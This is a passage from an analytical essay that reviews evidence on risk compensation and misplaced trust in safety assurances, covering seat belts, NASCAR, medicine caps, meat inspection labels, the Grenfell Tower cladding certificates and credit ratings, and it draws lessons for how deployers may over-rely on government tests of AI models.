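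The longer period also helps address Trammell's worry that people take time to respond. The estimated fall in deaths inside cars grew from about 4% in a law's first year to 8% after four years or more. It should have shrunk if drivers were gradually offsetting the benefit by driving less carefully.

All these results are inferences about behaviour from deaths, but researchers in Canada observed driving directly. When Newfoundland began enforcing a seat belt law, belt use there rose from 16% to 77%. The researchers recorded drivers' speeds, following distances, left turns in front of traffic and responses to amber lights, there and in Nova Scotia, which had no such law. Driving changed similarly in the two provinces, except that Newfoundland drivers slowed down on expressways.

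### Airbags and anti-lock brakes

Winston and colleagues studied individual drivers instead of state totals, following 1,307 drivers in Washington State from 1992 to 1996. Of these, 271 switched to a car with an airbag and 270 to one with anti-lock brakes. The researchers had no good data on how people drove, so they used official records of crashes and injuries. Neither device had a statistically significant effect on either outcome. Winston and colleagues concluded that drivers had traded the extra safety for faster trips.

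The data are too limited to support that conclusion. The original sample contained only 16 crashes with an evident injury or worse. The best estimate was that airbags cut the chance of such a crash by 20%, but the margin of error runs from a cut of about 70% to a rise of about 30%. Winston and colleagues compared the 20% with an engineering prediction of up to 40%, which would mean that drivers offset about half the benefit. But elsewhere in the paper they give 40% as the prediction for deaths and 20% as the prediction for injuries. Compared with the injury prediction, the estimate would mean that drivers offset none of the benefit.

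Winston and colleagues' more useful finding is that safety-conscious drivers were more likely to get airbags and anti-lock brakes, so a simple comparison of drivers with and without them would mistake the effect of the owners' caution for an effect of the equipment. They also cite some direct evidence about behaviour, a report that taxi drivers with anti-lock brakes left shorter gaps to the vehicle in front.

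Two of the three researchers, Maheshri and Winston, have since become more sceptical of their whole field. In *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, they argue that controlled experiments, data on individuals and population totals all have fundamental limitations for studying car safety.

### Why racing drivers give back more

Stock-car racing, whose main American organisation is NASCAR, avoids some of these problems. Everyone must use the required safety equipment, so careful drivers don't end up in safer cars by choice. Insurance Journal's *Auto Safety Backfires at NASCAR, Says Professor* (2007) quotes the economist Russell Sobel as saying that researchers can also watch the same drivers on the same tracks as their cars change.

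Sobel and Nesbit (2007), in *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly*, used about two decades of race and accident records. Building Speed's *NASCAR Drivers' Risky Behavior and the Peltzman Effect* (2015) quotes their main estimate that making cars 10% safer led to about 2% more reckless driving. If this means 10% fewer injuries per crash and 2% more crashes, injuries fall by 8.2% instead of 10%, so the additional crashes offset about 18% of the safety benefit.

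Pope and Tollison (2010), in *Rubbin' Is Racin'*, studied crashes before and after NASCAR began requiring a restraint that protects the head and neck. NASCAR introduced the rule in 2001, the year Dale Earnhardt died in a crash. They found that the rule was followed by more accidents on the track and greater risk to spectators and pit crews. According to ABC News' *Crashing Lessons From NASCAR*, crashes were more common five years later, but nobody had died in about 3,000 of them. (NASCAR had also cushioned the track walls and improved the seats.) The extra crashes therefore offset little of the drivers' gain in safety, but they endangered pit crews, whom the restraint didn't protect.

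Formula One is a more extreme case. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior* estimates that safety changes between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average, an offset of about 100%.

The likely reason, as Trammell suggests, is that drivers gain more from speed in racing. A commuter who drives 10% faster on a 20-minute trip saves less than two minutes and may get a fine. Racing drivers compete for prize money, and *Prize Structure and Performance* (Frick and Humphreys, 2011) found that average speeds were higher in NASCAR races with a larger spread between prizes. In terms of Hedlund's conditions, racers have more motivation to trade extra safety for speed, and no speed limit controls them on the open track.

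The contrast with ordinary driving is less certain than this explanation suggests. An 18% offset is within the margin of error of Cohen and Einav's seat belt study. Racing data may simply make a modest response easier to detect.

### Wilde's fixed target

The psychologist Gerald Wilde proposed risk homeostasis, a stronger version of risk compensation, in 1982. Cohen and Einav summarise it as the claim that people have a fixed target level of fatality risk and adjust their driving to meet it. If this is right, safety equipment would not reduce fatality risk for long unless it also changed how much risk people were willing to accept.

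Wilde pointed to Sweden, which switched from driving on the left to driving on the right in 1967. Building Speed reports that car insurance claims fell by 40% for six weeks before returning to normal, while deaths took about two years to return to their old level. This is decent evidence that people take more care when they feel in danger. But the return to normal could have happened without a fixed target level of risk, since Swedes may just have got used to driving on the right.

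Deaths inside cars fell after the seat-belt laws and stayed down, which is hard to explain under the theory. US road deaths per person also fell by more than half between the 1960s and 2012. Even NASCAR drivers, who have many reasons to speed, seem to have offset only about a fifth of their extra safety by driving more dangerously. The Formula One result does fit the theory, but it covers one sport over eleven seasons.

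The simpler explanation is that belts save lives and drivers only partly compensate, if at all. A defender of the theory could reply that the target has fallen as people have become more cautious, but this seems much less likely, because drivers in each state would have had to become more cautious at about the time their own state's belt law took effect.

### From drivers to deployers

When a clinic's manager trusts a government test too much, it is usually the patients who get bad medical advice, whereas a driver who trusts a seat belt too much is in the car when it crashes. The manager may face complaints or a lawsuit, but has less reason than the driver to notice and correct the mistake. The clinic's patients are therefore more like the pedestrians in Peltzman's figures and the pit crews at NASCAR races than like the drivers.

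A seat belt also protects drivers whatever they believe about it, so if they lose a fifth of its benefit by driving less carefully, they still keep four fifths. Some government testing has a similar benefit, because developers fix the faults that testers find. But the assurance itself gives the clinic only information, and the fixes may be unrelated to how the clinic uses the model. If the government tested the model for help with biological weapons, for example, the clinic's patients may have gained nothing from the test, in which case any cut in transcript reading leaves them worse off. A low offset in car research is therefore no reason to expect little harm from misplaced trust in an AI assurance.

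Drivers also feel the belt on every trip, and near misses remind them that it has limits. A manager may read about a government test once and never learn that the chatbot gave a patient bad advice. Airbags are a closer comparison, because drivers have to take them on trust until a crash, but the evidence about them is among the weakest. The main road studies also didn't measure how much protection drivers thought they had, so they can't show whether drivers overrated it, as Viscusi argued parents did with child-resistant aspirin bottles.

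Motive probably does matter for AI deployers too. A start-up trying to launch an AI product before its competitors is more like a racing driver, while a clinic that only wants to replace its answering machine is more like a commuter. An assurance is more likely to make the start-up bolder than the clinic.

Studies of AI assurances also have to account for who chooses the safer product. Careful clinics may be more likely to choose a government-tested model, just as careful drivers bought airbags. They could then have better safety records than other clinics even if they had all cut their own checks after hearing about the test. To detect the cut, researchers would have to follow the same clinics from before the announcement and record how many transcripts each clinic read and how many of its patients came to harm.

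## Safety caps, food inspection and food labels

A parent who relies too heavily on a child-resistant cap endangers a child, much as a clinic that relies too heavily on a government test of an AI model endangers its patients. Like AI models, medicine and raw meat are checked or improved before sale, and their safety then depends on how the buyer handles them. To demonstrate lulling, researchers would have to know how safe people thought a product was, how safe it actually was, and how much care people took with it. The best-known studies measured one or two of these and inferred the rest.

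### Child-resistant caps

In 1972 the US Food and Drug Administration required protective caps on aspirin and some other medicines. If the caps worked and parents behaved as before, aspirin poisonings among young children should have fallen below their existing trend. Viscusi found no significant drop below that trend. Meanwhile, poisonings from other painkillers, which the aspirin rule did not cover, rose from 1.1 per 1,000 children under five in 1971 to 1.5 in 1980.

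Wichita Liberty's *Regulations, even well-intentioned, may be dangerous*, a political blog post, quotes Viscusi's conclusion. Viscusi attributed 47% of the rise to an upward shift that began in 1972 and that higher sales could not explain, and estimated that this shift caused 3,500 extra poisonings a year. (The blog misreports these as 3,500 deaths.) The rates imply roughly the same figure. America had about 16 million children under five in 1980, so 47% of an extra 0.4 per 1,000 is about 3,000 a year, and rounding in the two rates could explain the difference. But Viscusi's estimate has the same weakness as Peltzman's forecast of road deaths. It attributes the shift to the rule only because the shift began at the same time and sales don't explain it.

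Viscusi thought parents had become less careful in two ways. Some left the caps off because they were hard to open, so the bottle had no protection. Others may have become more relaxed about where they kept medicine, which would expose children to every bottle in the cupboard, capped or not. Viscusi called this an "indivisibility" in safety precautions and found a similar pattern for prescription drugs and for cleaning and polishing agents.

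An adult with stiff fingers may leave a cap off without holding any view about safety, so leaving caps off is not necessarily lulling. The spread to other products also doesn't prove that parents misjudged the caps. Suppose a parent values the yearly risk from aspirin at $8, the risk from an uncapped painkiller at $5, and the bother of locking the cupboard at $10. Locking removes both risks, which total $13, so the parent locks it. If a cap halves the aspirin risk, the total falls to $9 and the parent stops locking. The child is now exposed to both medicines, although the parent has judged everything correctly. Viscusi thought it possible but unlikely that fully rational decisions could produce an effect as large as the one in the data, so he preferred lulling as the explanation.

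The poisoning figures can't settle this because they don't measure what parents believed. Viscusi and Cavallo's later study of lighters did measure beliefs, and found no clear overestimate. Lighters are a different product, so this finding does not refute the aspirin result, but it weakens the assumption behind that result.

The US Consumer Product Safety Commission, which took over the packaging rules in 1973, judged them much more favourably. CPSC's *Child Resistant Packaging Saves Lives* estimates that the packaging had saved about 700 children since the early 1970s, counting both aspirin and oral prescription medicines. Commission staff found that death rates from these medicines fell even after allowing for the general decline in accidental child deaths and for changes in how much medicine people used. The commission was assessing its own programme, but the adjustments are reasonable.

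Both estimates could be right, because the commission counted deaths and Viscusi counted poisonings. A cap that only slows a child down might reduce how many pills each child swallows without changing the number of poisonings. The commission's estimate also covers medicines with safety caps, whereas most of the harm Viscusi reported came from medicines without them. Viscusi acknowledges in *Consumer Behavior and the Safety Effects of Product Safety Regulation* that the regulation's precise effect cannot be separated from the effects of other changes in behaviour during the 1970s. The case for some lulling is fairly good, but the 3,500 figure is much less certain than readers might assume from how often it is repeated.

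Caps left off are still a problem. Scientific American's *Why a Safety Device That Can Stop Overdoses by Kids Isn't Widely Used* describes a plastic valve, costing pennies, that fits in the neck of a bottle and slows the flow of liquid medicine if the cap is unfastened. Liquid medicines account for roughly 10,000 emergency visits a year, but most manufacturers have not adopted the valve because of cost concerns and regulators' inaction. Safe Kids' *Keeping Kids Safe Around Medicine* (2020) still reminds parents that "child-resistant" does not mean "child-proof" and advises them to put medicine away even if the next dose is due in a few hours.

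### The inspection mark on raw meat

The federal inspection mark on American meat is probably the closest earlier parallel to a government test of an AI model, because it is accurate but covers less than many buyers assume. In the early 1970s, meat that passed inspection carried the words "U.S. Inspected and Passed", and the poultry mark read "Inspected for Wholesomeness". The inspectors did not look for salmonella, which is visible only under a microscope, and a poultry inspector might examine more than 10,000 birds a day.

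The American Public Health Association and the other plaintiffs accepted that nobody could test every bird. But they objected that the mark gave shoppers a false sense of security, and asked the Agriculture Department to add a warning with instructions on refrigeration, cooking and washing. The department refused, saying that consumers already knew raw meat was not sterile, that singling out meat would be unfair because other foods also carried salmonella, and that public education would work better than a label.

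In *American Public Health Association v. Earl Butz* (1974), the federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the department. The majority reasoned that salmonella can be inherent in meat and that ordinary cooking makes it harmless, so its presence did not make meat "adulterated" under the law, and the mark was not false. American "housewives and cooks", the majority added, were normally "not ignorant or stupid". It also reasoned that Congress could not have meant the mark to promise that meat was free of salmonella, because Congress had never expected inspectors to use microscopes.

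Judge Spottswood Robinson dissented, arguing that whether a label misleads depends on what shoppers take it to mean, not on what Congress intended. The plaintiffs had offered evidence that many shoppers thought the government had checked the meat for salmonella. A study for the Agriculture Department and the Food and Drug Administration had also concluded that most of the public barely knew salmonella existed, at a time when it made more than two million Americans ill each year. Robinson wanted a trial to weigh this evidence, but the majority upheld a ruling that had decided the case without one.

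Robinson's evidence concerned what people believed about the mark, while the majority also made a claim about behaviour, that the mark would not cause people to "abandon customary methods of preparing food for the table". A shopper could easily misread the mark and still roast a chicken until it was safe, out of habit. Neither side had data on whether people who trusted the mark cooked less thoroughly, so the case provides good evidence that people misunderstood the mark but no evidence of lulling.

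The majority's argument would be much weaker for AI. Customary cooking practices protect even a cook who has never heard of salmonella, but a clinic that has just bought its first chatbot has no customary checks that would catch the mistake if its manager misread a government test.

### Safe-handling labels

Twenty years after the ruling, the department required much of what the plaintiffs had asked for. Since 1994, it has required safe-handling instructions on raw and partly cooked meat and poultry, according to Brophy, Cates and colleagues (2025), in *Consumer Labeling Research*. A pack of chicken now carries both the government's assurance and instructions for what the cook still has to do.

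The early evidence on these labels came from surveys. *Evaluation of Safe Food-Handling Instructions on Raw Meat and Poultry Products* (Yang and colleagues, 2000) used telephone interviews with 14,262 adults, 51% of whom had seen the label. The interviewers also asked whether the label had changed how people handled raw meat. Even sincere answers are hard to interpret, because the label was only one of many sources of advice. In a 1996 survey, 10% of respondents said they had switched from rarer hamburgers to medium or well-done ones. But when asked where they had learned to cook hamburgers safely, 71% named newspapers, 71% named television or radio, and 50% named labels.

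The Agriculture Department's Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS) later commissioned an experiment in which researchers watched 251 people prepare breakfast sausages, eggs and a fruit salad in a test kitchen. The researchers had added harmless, traceable bacteria to the sausages. They randomly gave some participants packs with the standard safety label and others packs that merged the safety advice into the manufacturer's cooking instructions.

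The new packaging made no detectable difference to how people cooked. Of those who had it, 55% checked the sausages with a thermometer, compared with 50% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Before cooking, 42% of those with the new packaging tried to wash their hands, compared with 44% of the others. The bacteria spread equally in both groups. Overall, they reached the melon in the fruit salad in a quarter of cases.

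Yet when interviewed afterwards, 40% of those with the new packaging said they had used a thermometer because of the label, compared with 16% of the others. That gap is 24 percentage points, but the groups' actual behaviour differed by only 5. This is a good reason to distrust surveys that ask people whether a label changed their behaviour, including the telephone survey from the 1990s.

An earlier experiment for FSIS compared the standard label with three redesigned ones. According to Food Safety News, one redesign improved handwashing but nothing else, and participants looked at the manufacturer's cooking instructions sooner and for longer than at the safety label. FSIS then rejected consumer groups' petition for a new label, according to Food Safety Magazine's *USDA FSIS Will Not Change SHI Label* (2022). Brophy and colleagues later tested nine more designs on 2,400 people. Two were better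 than the current label at attracting attention, but none did detectably better on the other outcomes, such as making people think about the risk of illness.

Neither experiment compared a label with no label, so these results don't show that safety labels are useless. The *Analysis Plan for the Behavior Change Study* assigned everyone in the earlier experiment to the current label or one of the three redesigns, and all the sausage packs had safety instructions. The results suggest that rewording an instruction changes behaviour very little, so adding a caveat to an AI assurance may not undo much of the false confidence the assurance creates.

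### Did meat regulation make cooks careless?

In 1996 the Agriculture Department introduced a stricter system that required meat and poultry plants to identify and control the points where contamination could occur. Miljkovic, Nganje and Onyango (2009), in *Offsetting behavior and the benefits of food safety regulation*, proposed that consumers responded by taking less care, and that this may have increased food poisoning. If true, this would be a serious example of lulling, because the rule covered processing plants but not farms, shops or kitchens.

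The best data come from a larger survey. Nganje, Miljkovic and Voica (2016), in *Food Safety Information, Changes in Risk Perceptions, and Offsetting Behavior*, asked 2,552 American shoppers how they liked their hamburgers cooked, three times at two-week intervals. The first questionnaire did not mention food safety. The second described the illnesses and deaths caused by a dangerous strain of *E. coli* and explained that thorough cooking kills it. The third reported that the new system had greatly reduced bacteria in processing plants and that officials considered American meat the safest in the world. An earlier report on the same data, *Offsetting Behavior and the Benefits of Food Safety Policies* (Nganje, Miljkovic and colleagues, 2007), gives the scale as 1 for well done, 2 for medium and 3 for rare.

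| Information given | Average hamburger preference | Average perceived risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.962 | 1.417 |
| *E. coli* warning | 1.377 | 1.454 |
| Reassurance about processing plants | 1.964 | 1.324 |

In *Offsetting Behavior* (Miljkovic, Nganje and Ndembe, 2008), a warning moved people towards well-done hamburgers, but by the third round their average preference was almost exactly what it had been at the start. The researchers describe the final preference for rare meat as "even higher than before", but the difference is 0.002 on a three-point scale. They also write that people strongly preferred rare hamburgers at the outset, but the average answer then was medium.

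Everyone received the information in the same order, and no group got the warning and then no further information for two weeks. The return to medium hamburgers could therefore be due to the reassurance or to the fear wearing off. Perceived risk ended slightly below its starting point, which fading fear alone would not explain, so the reassurance may have changed people's beliefs. But their stated preferences were no riskier than before they had read anything, and nobody observed them cooking.

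The statistical analysis adds less than it appears to. Nganje and colleagues report that positive information made people less likely to choose well-done hamburgers, especially through a factor they call "locus of control", meaning how far people think their own actions affect the risk. But they measured that factor by asking people how tender they liked their beef, what taste they preferred and where they liked the beef to come from. Those answers are very likely related to how people like their hamburgers cooked. The model also estimates a gap of nearly two points between the first and third rounds, although their averages are almost identical.

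The theory behind the work can't serve as evidence either. In the model, a consumer chooses how much to spend on care, *y*, to minimise

π(*y*) × *L*(*x*) + *y*

where π is the chance of illness, *L* is the loss if it happens and *x* is the amount spent on regulation. Like the clinic in the worked model, the consumer takes less care when there is less to lose, and the model assumes that regulation lowers *L*. The 2007 report concludes that food safety spending will "always induce offsetting behavior", but this follows from the assumptions. It does not establish that real cooks behave this way, or by how much.

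The 2016 paper reports that yearly food poisoning outbreaks almost tripled after the system came in, even as bacteria became less common, and suggests that careless consumers may help to explain the gap. But the 2007 report's evidence for the decline in bacteria comes from FoodNet, a federal programme that counts laboratory-confirmed infections in people. By 2005, infections with the dangerous *E. coli* strain had fallen by 29% and *Listeria* infections by 32% from their 1996–98 levels. These infections should not have fallen so much if consumers had become careless enough to cancel the benefit of cleaner meat. Health officials also began collecting outbreak reports more actively in 1998, which would have increased the count even if no more people had fallen ill.

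In *Offsetting Behavior and the Benefits of Food Safety Policies in Vegetable Preparation*, Ndembe, from the same group, concludes that telling consumers about a similar rule for vegetables would make them lax. But no such rule existed, so the study shows at most how people respond to a hypothetical one.

### Low-fat and organic labels

Low-fat and organic labels are often cited as examples of a *halo effect*, in which one good quality leads people to assume others. The best-known experiment on low-fat labels is by Brian Wansink, who ran a food laboratory at Cornell University, and the marketing researcher Pierre Chandon. They reported in 2006 that people at a university open house took about 28% more M&M's when the sweets were labelled low-fat.

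It is unwise to rely on this result without independent replication, because Cornell concluded in 2018 that Wansink had committed academic misconduct, and journals have retracted more than a dozen of his papers. The low-fat paper was not among the six that the JAMA medical journals retracted in September 2018.

Even if the result holds, the experiment concerns how much people eat, not how safely they handle food. Eating more is closer to bolder use than to reduced checking. If a low-fat snack had 15% fewer calories than the ordinary version, someone who ate 28% more of it would take in about 9% more calories, which more than offsets the reduction. But this person has not skipped any precaution against contamination, so the result is no evidence that a shopper who trusts an inspection mark will undercook chicken.

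The evidence on organic labels is sounder but mostly concerns beliefs. In 2010 the psychologists Jonathon Schuldt and Norbert Schwarz showed students the nutrition label of some Oreo cookies. Those who read that the cookies contained organic flour and sugar judged them lower in calories and suitable for eating more often, although the calorie count on the label was the same. In another experiment, students were more forgiving of a dieter who skipped exercise if she had chosen an organic dessert over an ordinary one. Both experiments recorded students' judgments, and nobody ate anything. An organic label certifies how farmers and manufacturers produced the food, so the students had misjudged what it covers.

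### Lulling or only a wrong belief

Of these cases, only the medicine caps give substantial evidence of lulling, and even there Viscusi had to infer what parents believed. The meat mark and the organic label show that people easily extend an assurance to hazards it doesn't cover. One kind of lulling has to start with this mistake, but people can hold a wrong belief without acting on it, particularly when their behavior is habitual.

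| Case | What researchers know about beliefs | What they know about behaviour | Best reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine caps | Inferred from poisonings | Caps left off; more poisonings from other painkillers | Probably some lulling, of uncertain size |
| Child-resistant lighters | People felt safer, without clearly overrating the feature | Estimated from perceived risk | No clear lulling |
| Meat inspection mark | Evidence that many shoppers thought it covered salmonella | None | Wrong belief |
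| Hamburger survey | Perceived risk fell slightly after reassurance | Stated preferences returned to their starting point | Reassurance or fading fear |
| Low-fat label | Label may suggest that a larger portion is acceptable | People reportedly took more | Bolder use, if the result holds |
| Organic label | People underestimated calories | None | Wrong belief |

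## Certificates that professionals relied on: Grenfell Tower and credit ratings

Architects, building inspectors and bond investors should know how to test a product, unlike most shoppers and parents, but many still accept a certificate without looking into it. At Grenfell Tower in London, several firms and a council allowed dangerous cladding to be used because they relied on a misleading certificate that none of them had read properly, though they would probably have checked little without one. According to research on credit ratings, a certificate can also be valuable simply because it satisfies a rule.

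The Grenfell Tower fire of 14 June 2017 killed 72 people. It spread mainly through cladding panels installed during a refurbishment that finished the year before. A public inquiry published its final report in September 2024.

### What the manufacturer knew

Each panel consisted of two thin aluminium sheets bonded to a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns readily. Arconic made the material in France and sold it as Reynobond 55 PE. Builders could rivet it flat to a wall or, as at Grenfell, have a specialist firm fold it into shallow trays called cassettes, which hang on rails.

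Moore-Bick, Akbor and Istephan (2024), in *The testing and marketing of key products*, found that Arconic had commissioned fire tests of the panel's riveted and cassette forms in December 2004. The riveted form earned Class B in the European fire classification, which runs from A1 down to F. An Arconic manager later wrote that the company had got this result by "arranging" the system to pass. The testers stopped the cassette test after 850 seconds because the panel was giving off too much heat. Arconic treated this as a fluke, did not test cassettes again until 2011, and told customers that the product was Class B in either form.

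Arconic needed a certificate from the British Board of Agrément (BBA) to sell the panels for British housing projects. Heath's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry diary week 28* calls the BBA the construction sector's most trusted certifying body. The application form asked for all relevant data from the previous three years, but Arconic left out the failed test. When the BBA asked for fire data on the plastic-core panel, Arconic sent only the riveted result. The inquiry concluded that this was deliberate and dishonest.

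In 2011 the testers had to stop a second cassette test early. Two days after Arconic heard about it, the BBA confirmed to the company that the certificate remained valid, and Arconic still did not report the result. The cassettes were eventually rated Class E, which one Spanish customer described as "close to spontaneous combustion". By February 2014 Arconic had also reclassified the riveted panels as Class E and told its sales staff. That April its British sales representative sent the old certificate to the cladding firm working on Grenfell without mentioning the change.

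### What the certificate covered

The BBA had issued the certificate in January 2008. According to its first page, the panels "may be regarded as having a Class 0 surface". Class 0 was a British rating based on how flames spread across a material's surface and how much heat the material adds to a fire. But Arconic had supplied passing British test results only for a fire-retardant version of the panel. For the plastic-core version, the BBA's witnesses pointed to government guidance that accepted either Class 0 or European Class B on the outside of tall buildings. The two ratings come from different tests, though, so a Class B result does not show that a panel would reach Class 0.

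The certificate showed both methods of fixing the panel without distinguishing how they behaved in a fire. Arconic had hidden the difference, but the BBA made this easier by agreeing to certify the panel as it left the factory, although builders never used it in that state. The BBA also asked outside fire specialists for advice on the panel's back surface, then dropped the request before they gave any.

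A careful reader could have found some of the certificate's limits. The British test results were for fire-retardant panels only, and the fire section included a warning that other colours might perform differently. The certificate did not cover smoke silver or white, the colours of Grenfell's panels. But it did not mention that the cassettes had failed a test.

### Who read it

According to the *Phase 2 Report* (Moore-Bick, Akbor and Istephan, 2024), Arconic sent the certificate to the cladding firm, Harley, on 23 April 2014. Within a day, Harley had forwarded it to the main contractor, Rydon, and Rydon had forwarded it to the architects, Studio E. Nobody along the way studied the section on fire.

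| Party | What its people did with the certificate | What they assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Studio E (architects) | The lead architect looked at it briefly and never read the fire section. | Rydon was now responsible for judging materials. |
| Rydon (main contractor) | Simon Lawrence forwarded it without studying the fire section. | The panels were suitable, because Rydon had put up similar ones before. |
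| Harley (cladding firm) | The owner had read it in 2008. The designer never thought there might be one. | Studio E had checked everything in its specification. |
| CEP (the firm that made the cassettes) | Geof Blades thought it gave the plastic-core panels a Class 0 rating. | Class 0 meant that the material was barely combustible. |
| Council building control | The officer read the first page at most. | The professionals on the project knew what they were doing. |

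People made the same kind of assumption about their own colleagues. Studio E's lead architect trusted junior assistants to complete the specification, and one of those assistants assumed that the lead architect had checked the materials. Harley's owner assumed that his technical manager had checked them, but the manager had not considered the question.

In November 2014 Claire Williams, who worked for the client, remembered an earlier fire at another London block and emailed Rydon to ask how fire-retardant the new cladding was. The inquiry found no record of a reply. In July 2016 the council issued its own certificate that the finished work complied with the building regulations.

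Several separate checks were supposed to stop a dangerous panel. If four checkers work independently and each catches half of all dangerous products, only one dangerous product in 16 gets past them all. If all four rely on a single certifier who catches half, one in two gets through. A fifth firm that also relied on the certifier would catch no more, although it might make everyone feel safer.

### The insulation

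The insulation behind the panels was combustible foam, mostly Celotex RS5000. Government guidance recommended that insulation on buildings over 18 metres tall be of "limited combustibility", a stricter standard than Class 0 because it covers the whole material, not only its surface. The alternative was to show that a complete wall could pass a large fire test. Celotex advertised RS5000 as suitable for tall buildings on the basis of such a test, but the claim applied only to walls identical to the one tested. Celotex had also added fire-resistant boards to the test wall and concealed this from customers.

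Harley's technical manager received the product information and did nothing with it. Harley's owner assumed that the technical manager had read it. The building control officer accepted the test claim without comparing the tested wall with Grenfell's, which he later admitted was a serious failing. When RS5000 ran short, Harley used another combustible product, Kingspan K15, and at first told no one. Harley's project manager had consulted an out-of-date certificate that happened to be in the office files.

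Both products also had certificates from Local Authority Building Control (LABC), which represents councils' building control departments. A passage from the inquiry's report, reposted on the local forum Hereford Voice, describes an assessor who agreed to work on an LABC certificate partly because someone else would check it. The second reviewer said he would probably not have looked beyond the BBA certificate. An inspector who consulted LABC for another opinion could therefore be relying on the BBA's assessment alone.

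LABC also misunderstood the standard. Inside Housing's *Grenfell insulation firm intentionally dishonestly secured certificate saying product could be used* reports that in January 2014 LABC's technical sales director told an enquirer that K15 could be called a material of limited combustibility because it was Class 0. The inquiry found similar confusion among government officials and other certifiers. It also criticised the government for failing to publicise a 2001 test in which panels with polyethylene cores burned violently.

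### How much the certificate contributed

The inquiry found dishonesty at Arconic, poor judgement at the BBA and incompetence among the firms at Grenfell. If Arconic had been honest, the BBA would have known that the cassettes were dangerous and could hardly have put an unqualified Class 0 rating on the first page of its certificate. Even a careless reader might then have noticed a problem.

Competent firms would probably have rejected the panels even with the same misleading certificate. An expert on building façades told the inquiry that a cladding firm could reasonably rely on BBA certificates, but that he would have expected its technical staff to examine the details. Moore-Bick and colleagues concluded that a competent firm would also have asked Arconic about its tests. Arconic might have lied, as it had when a customer asked about cassettes in 2010. But a competent firm would have known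 that polyethylene burns and heard about recent fires abroad in towers with similar panels.

Some people working on Grenfell did know that the cladding could fail in a fire, so its certificate had not falsely reassured them. Rydon and Harley staff had inspected melted and warped aluminium composite material (ACM) panels after a fire at one of their earlier projects in 2012. In March 2015 Harley's technical manager wrote in an email that "the ACM will be gone rather quickly in a fire". He denied meaning that the panels were combustible, but the inquiry did not believe him.

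There is also good evidence that these firms would have checked little even without the certificate. Rydon and Harley had settled on ACM by mid-March 2014, more than five weeks before Arconic sent the certificate. They had a financial reason to want ACM. Harley offered to cut its price by £419,627 for a switch to ACM cassettes, and Rydon told the client that the saving would be £293,368.

Harley's designer proposed insulation for the panels between the windows without seeing a certificate for it or investigating how it would behave in a fire. Harley later switched to Styrofoam and didn't check that either. If certificates had been taking the place of checks, one would expect Harley to have been more careful where it had no certificate, but it wasn't. As in the worked model of the clinic, a firm that already does almost no checking can't reduce it much further.

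But a certificate can do harm without reducing anyone's checks. Inside Housing's *Grenfell cladding contractor took it on trust that products complied* reports that Harley's owner reviewed the Reynobond certificate in 2008 and was then content to use ACM on high-rise buildings. Rydon later assumed that the panels were suitable because it had used similar ones with Harley. Rydon's confidence in 2014 may therefore have rested partly on one man's reading of the certificate six years earlier. Arconic's sales staff believed that housing projects always required a BBA certificate. Without one, Reynobond might never have been an option for Grenfell, however little anyone there checked.

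None of this evidence shows how often professionals rely on certificates they haven't read. An inquiry investigates the project that ended in disaster, not the teams that read the same certificate and chose another panel. Building's *Failures in refurbishment job that led to fire ‘likely widespread’* reports that the inquiry thought such failings were probably common in the industry, and Arconic's sales representative testified that customers' lack of curiosity about fire was more normal than otherwise. The government later found ACM cladding on more than 400 other tall buildings in England, which shows how widely builders used it but not how many of them had read a certificate first.

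Heath reports that contractors and building control officers told the inquiry they had trusted the products because of their BBA certificates. This may be true, but witnesses who had checked nothing would also have reason to blame a certificate after a fire. The building control officer did not mention looking at the cladding certificate until he was in the witness box, and the inquiry treated that recollection as unreliable.

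### How credit ratings gained official force

A credit rating is a grade for how likely a borrower is to repay. American regulators wrote ratings into their rules, so researchers have been able to separate the effect of the information in a rating from the effect of what the rating legally permits.

In 1936 US bank regulators barred banks from buying bonds that the recognised rating manuals classed as speculative. From 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) let brokers hold less capital against bonds with good ratings from a "nationally recognized" agency. Rules for insurers and money market funds came to use ratings too. A fund manager could therefore satisfy a rule by pointing to a bond's rating without knowing anything else about it, but carefully studying an unrated bond might not be enough. In *The Siskel and Ebert of Financial Markets?* (1999), the law professor Frank Partnoy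 argued that the agencies prospered by selling ratings that satisfied regulations, even when those ratings contained little new information.

In *Do Regulations Based on Credit Ratings Affect a Firm's Cost of Capital?* (2010), the economists Darren Kisgen and Philip Strahan separated the effect of a rating's regulatory status from the effect of the information it contains. Dominion Bond Rating Service, a Canadian agency, was already rating American companies when the SEC recognised it in 2003. Investors could already read its ratings, so recognition changed their regulatory status without adding any information about the companies. If investors had cared only about the information, bond prices should have stayed about the same.

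Instead, companies' borrowing costs moved in the direction of their Dominion ratings. A Dominion rating one notch better than the other agencies' lowered a company's borrowing cost by about 0.39 percentage points, or $390,000 a year on a $100 million bond. The effect was larger near the boundary between investment-grade and speculative bonds, where the rules matter most. That pattern would not obviously appear if investors had simply taken the SEC's recognition as a sign that Dominion was good at its job.

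*Tiebreaker* (Bongaerts, Cremers and Goetzmann, 2012) reached a similar conclusion about third ratings, which companies often bought from Fitch. These ratings added little information about credit quality. They mattered mainly when the two larger agencies, Moody's and Standard & Poor's, disagreed about whether a bond was investment grade, because the third rating could then determine how the rules classified it.

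Both studies measure what the licence is worth to borrowers, not whether investors analyse bonds less because of it. Manuel Adelino came closer to that question in *Do Investors Rely Only on Ratings?* (2009), which examined mortgage-backed securities from before the 2008 financial crisis. Among securities rated below AAA, the top grade, investors demanded higher yields on those that later did worse, so they seem to have known something that was not reflected in the ratings. Among AAA securities, yields did not predict later performance, which is consistent with the best rating discouraging analysis. But investors who never intended to do any analysis would also have chosen AAA securities, much as careful drivers chose airbags.

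### After the Dodd-Frank Act

The rating agencies had given top grades to many mortgage securities that failed in the financial crisis. Congress responded in 2010 with the Dodd-Frank Act, which ordered federal regulators to replace references to ratings in their rules with other standards of creditworthiness. Since 2013, national banks have had to determine for themselves that a bond's issuer can probably meet its commitments. They may still consult ratings but can't rely on them alone.

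If the licence had been the main thing holding back investors' own analysis, they should have done noticeably more once it was removed, but there is little sign that they did. In *The Use of Credit Ratings in the Delegated Management of Fixed Income Assets*, Baghai, Becker and Pitschner studied the instructions that investors give to bond fund managers and found no decline in the use of ratings. No federal rule forced investors to put ratings in these private contracts, but they seem to find ratings useful, perhaps because a rating is a cheap and simple way to limit what a manager may buy.

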